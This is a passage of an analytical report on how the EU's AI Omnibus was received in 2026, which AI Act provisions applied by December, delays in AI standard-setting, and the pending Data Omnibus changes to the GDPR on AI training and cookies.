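BEUC published a fuller assessment, *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), on the day the Council adopted the law. BEUC acknowledged that lawmakers had kept the stricter rules for credit scoring, access to healthcare and the pricing of life and health insurance, and it called the nudifier ban "welcome, albeit long overdue". It considered the delay the most consequential change.

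BEUC also wrote that consumers might go without the expected protections for "several more years". This exaggerates the delay itself, which lasts 12 to 16 months, but it could prove right for systems that reach the market before the new dates and never change significantly. The assessment does not mention Big Tech.

In July, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) summarised Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies. Many found the EU's simplification drive too slow, too costly and too complicated. Richard Longden of the chemicals company INEOS said the EU was "hardwired" to create rules, and Martynas Barysas of BusinessEurope said the effort was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks. Digital rights groups complained instead that the drive went too far.

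Dissatisfaction on both sides does not prove that the AI Omnibus struck a fair balance. The companies were judging about a dozen packages, on subjects from farming to defence. Their complaint about slowness applies poorly to the AI Omnibus, which took just over seven months from proposal to adoption and which critics had attacked as rushed.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She considers the Act too demanding, but she mainly objects that lawmakers moved the dates without changing the design. The same harmonised standards are meant to work in fields such as healthcare, policing and education, but a standard that suits one field may be almost meaningless in another. The deal lets one independent body check a product under both the AI Act and the relevant product law, but this helps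 only if enough bodies are qualified for both.

Raposo makes a similar point about regulatory sandboxes. The deal gave member states an extra year, until August 2027, to open one, and created an EU-level sandbox with priority access for smaller firms. A company that follows the agreed sandbox plan in good faith is safe from fines, but it remains liable for any harm it causes and gets no tax relief or similar reward. Raposo doubts that many companies will volunteer.

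Her argument works better for some parts of the Act than for others. She objects that only a few leading developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses the computing threshold for systemic risk, but those developers are also the most likely to cross it. As she says, the deal mostly just changes the compliance date for the seller of a hiring tool, but she does not discuss the machinery carve-out, which puts robot makers under a different law.

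Raposo also writes that if the EU had done more for innovation, people could easily have seen it as a concession to "profit and the tech lobby". She is not convinced that such complicated rules protect rights any better, since uncertainty favours companies with "enough lawyers, money and time". On this view, Big Tech may gain more from the complexity lawmakers left in place than from their changes. The lighter paperwork for smaller firms reduces that advantage only a little, because those firms must still meet most of the same requirements.

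In September, The Good Lobby (2026), the advocacy group that had publicised the "seven out of eight" figure in January, also worried that the package "might have complicated things even further".

In November, Philip Haynes, an emeritus professor of public policy at the University of Brighton, gave a milder academic verdict in *EU AI Act implementation*, written for the AI research project ALFIE. He wrote that the law "delivered for the business lobby" but also included needed protections against abuse. He mentions that Big Tech companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time, and that Merz argued for industrial AI, but he does not try to separate their influence. His essay is an informed overall judgement rather than a test of regulatory capture, meaning that an industry has come to control the rules written for it. Such a test would have to separate those influences and count the requests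 that lawmakers refused.

### What applied by December

Most of the Act's remaining provisions started to apply on 2 August 2026, apart from the postponed high-risk rules. The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the October update of the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline.

The nudifier ban followed on 2 December, as the European Commission confirmed in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the provisions in full. They require consent to be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and to cover the particular act of generating or altering the material. A woman who posts a holiday photograph of herself has therefore not agreed to let anyone undress her in it with AI, and consent to one such image would not cover another.

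On the same day, the grace period for marking AI-generated content ended. Every provider of an image or text generator in the EU must now mark its output in a machine-readable form, whether the generator is new or old. By 5 December, both duties had applied to existing generators for only three days, which is too short to judge how strictly the authorities will enforce them.

The standards matter more for the high-risk rules. CEN and CENELEC had promised to finish them in the last quarter of 2026, and on 1 September Raposo wrote that the work was still under way. If they also miss this target, companies will have less time to use the standards before the rules start to apply in December 2027, because that date is now fixed.

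On 27 November, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Act requires human oversight of a hiring tool, for instance, but a standard can specify what the seller has to build. A company that failed to change the law could still try to influence those details, and outsiders would find that process much harder to follow than a vote in Parliament.

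In October the Commission proposed to speed up standard-setting in general. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the aim is to cut the average time from six years to four. The Commission would set clearer deadlines, let companies use interim results to help show that they comply, and clarify when it can fall back on "common specifications" if full standards are not ready.

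The Commission had allowed a little over two years for the AI standards, which is shorter than these averages. Four years from its request would be May 2027, and six years would be May 2029, well after the high-risk rules start. Parliament and the Council must still approve the October proposal, so it may come too late to help with the December 2027 deadline.

The Commission's deadlines for its largest tasks under the amended Act, on overlapping duties and AI in machinery, are August 2027 and August 2028.

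### What became of the Data Omnibus

The Data Omnibus, with the changes to the GDPR that developers of large models wanted most, was still a proposal in December 2026.

At first the member states seemed likely to reject most of the proposed changes to the GDPR. Early in 2026, the Council's first compromise deleted the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, and Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* concluded that governments were blocking the reform. That conclusion was premature, because the position the Council announced on 21 October kept the existing definition but accepted the Commission's main idea on AI training (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

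| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI on personal data | Companies may rely on "legitimate interest" instead of consent | The same, with an explicit reference to people's right to object |
| Definition of personal data | Pseudonymised data may fall outside the GDPR | No new definition, but new rules on pseudonymisation, under which some recipients could still treat the data as non-personal |
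| Cookies | Websites must respect a choice that users make once, for example in their browser; no consent needed to measure audiences | No such central choice; no consent needed to measure audiences, provide a service or keep a device secure |

Legitimate interest is a ground in the GDPR that lets a company use personal data without asking, if its interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned. AI developers often rely on it already, but KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that its use for training has been legally disputed. The new clause would write that use into the law. A social network could then train a model on someone's posts from 2012 with much less fear of losing in court. That person could object, but would first have to find out that the company was using the posts.

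The clause would mainly give large developers legal certainty about something many of them already do. But Max Schrems of the privacy group noyb said that European governments had never given America's large technology companies a bigger gift. The group argues that the clause would establish in advance that a company's interest outweighs people's rights whenever AI is involved, even for people who have never been its customers. It also points out that the GDPR's right to object would apply without the new reference to it. This criticism is fair, because the Council's safeguard mostly repeats existing law.

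noyb argues that most European companies have neither the data nor the capital to compete with US corporations. This argument is stronger here than it was for the AI Omnibus. A later deadline for hiring tools helps any company that sells one, but permission to use old personal data is worth most to companies such as Google and Meta, which have collected it for decades.

noyb is less reliable on the politics. It says that the Council approved the clause "with the support of Germany", but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against the Council's position, together with Austria and Estonia. Germany may still have liked the AI clause, since the objections Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. noyb also notes that Ireland, which led the talks in the Council, hosts the EU headquarters of most US and Chinese AI companies.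 That gives Ireland an interest in the result, but it is not evidence of what the companies asked the Irish government to do.

Governments divided differently over data protection than they had over machinery. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted companies to justify any use of real personal data for AI training and then to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR should not contain special rules for one technology. Denmark, which had joined Spain in resisting the transfer of product laws, was now among the countries pushing for further changes to data protection.

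Germany again pushed hardest. In late September it stopped a vote in the Council and proposed to exempt certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR as "low-risk" users of data. Even some of its allies rejected the idea. Like Germany's request on machinery, this proposal had little to do with what Google or Meta wanted.

Talks between the institutions cannot begin until Parliament adopts a position, which it expects to do in February 2027. Its two lead negotiators, the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand and Aura Salla of the EPP, disagree sharply. Kaljurand rules out compromises on data protection and doubts that weakening it can make Europe more competitive. Salla wants a real deregulation agenda and believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through.

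noyb graded more than 1,000 of these amendments in noyb's *Ranking* (2026), which asks who in Parliament fights for privacy "and who for Big Tech". The two are not exact opposites. An exemption for small bakeries and sports clubs would reduce privacy without doing anything for Big Tech.

### Why both sides see a precedent

BEUC ended its June assessment by warning that the next law "must not repeat these mistakes". For consumer and digital rights groups, the AI Omnibus showed that companies could get a law reopened before it applied, and the Data Omnibus will test whether they can do the same to established law. The GDPR has applied since 2018, so nobody can justify weakening it by citing a deadline that companies are not ready to meet or standards that do not exist yet. If Parliament accepts large cuts to it anyway, the critics will have much better evidence that well-organised companies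 can reopen any law they dislike.

The Commission had again proposed the law without a full impact assessment. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the data protection authorities' objections supported the governments that opposed the new definition of personal data. Muna Turki reports on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page that a European Trade Union Institute study, published in November, concluded that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used the GDPR's right of access to find out what data the company held about them and to defend their rights at work. Google had asked the Commission to limit the right of access.

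Business groups also treat the AI Omnibus as a beginning, and those that supported it wanted the EU to keep simplifying its rules. Siemens had complained about data law as much as about the AI Act. If Parliament rejects the main GDPR changes, companies will have reason to think they got the AI delay mainly because the standards were late.

Salla supports looser data rules without supporting Big Tech. She would prefer European companies to use European data, and has suggested including the data in trade talks with Washington so that US companies at least have to pay for it. But the Council's clause on AI training contains no such condition, so US developers would benefit from it on the same terms as European ones.
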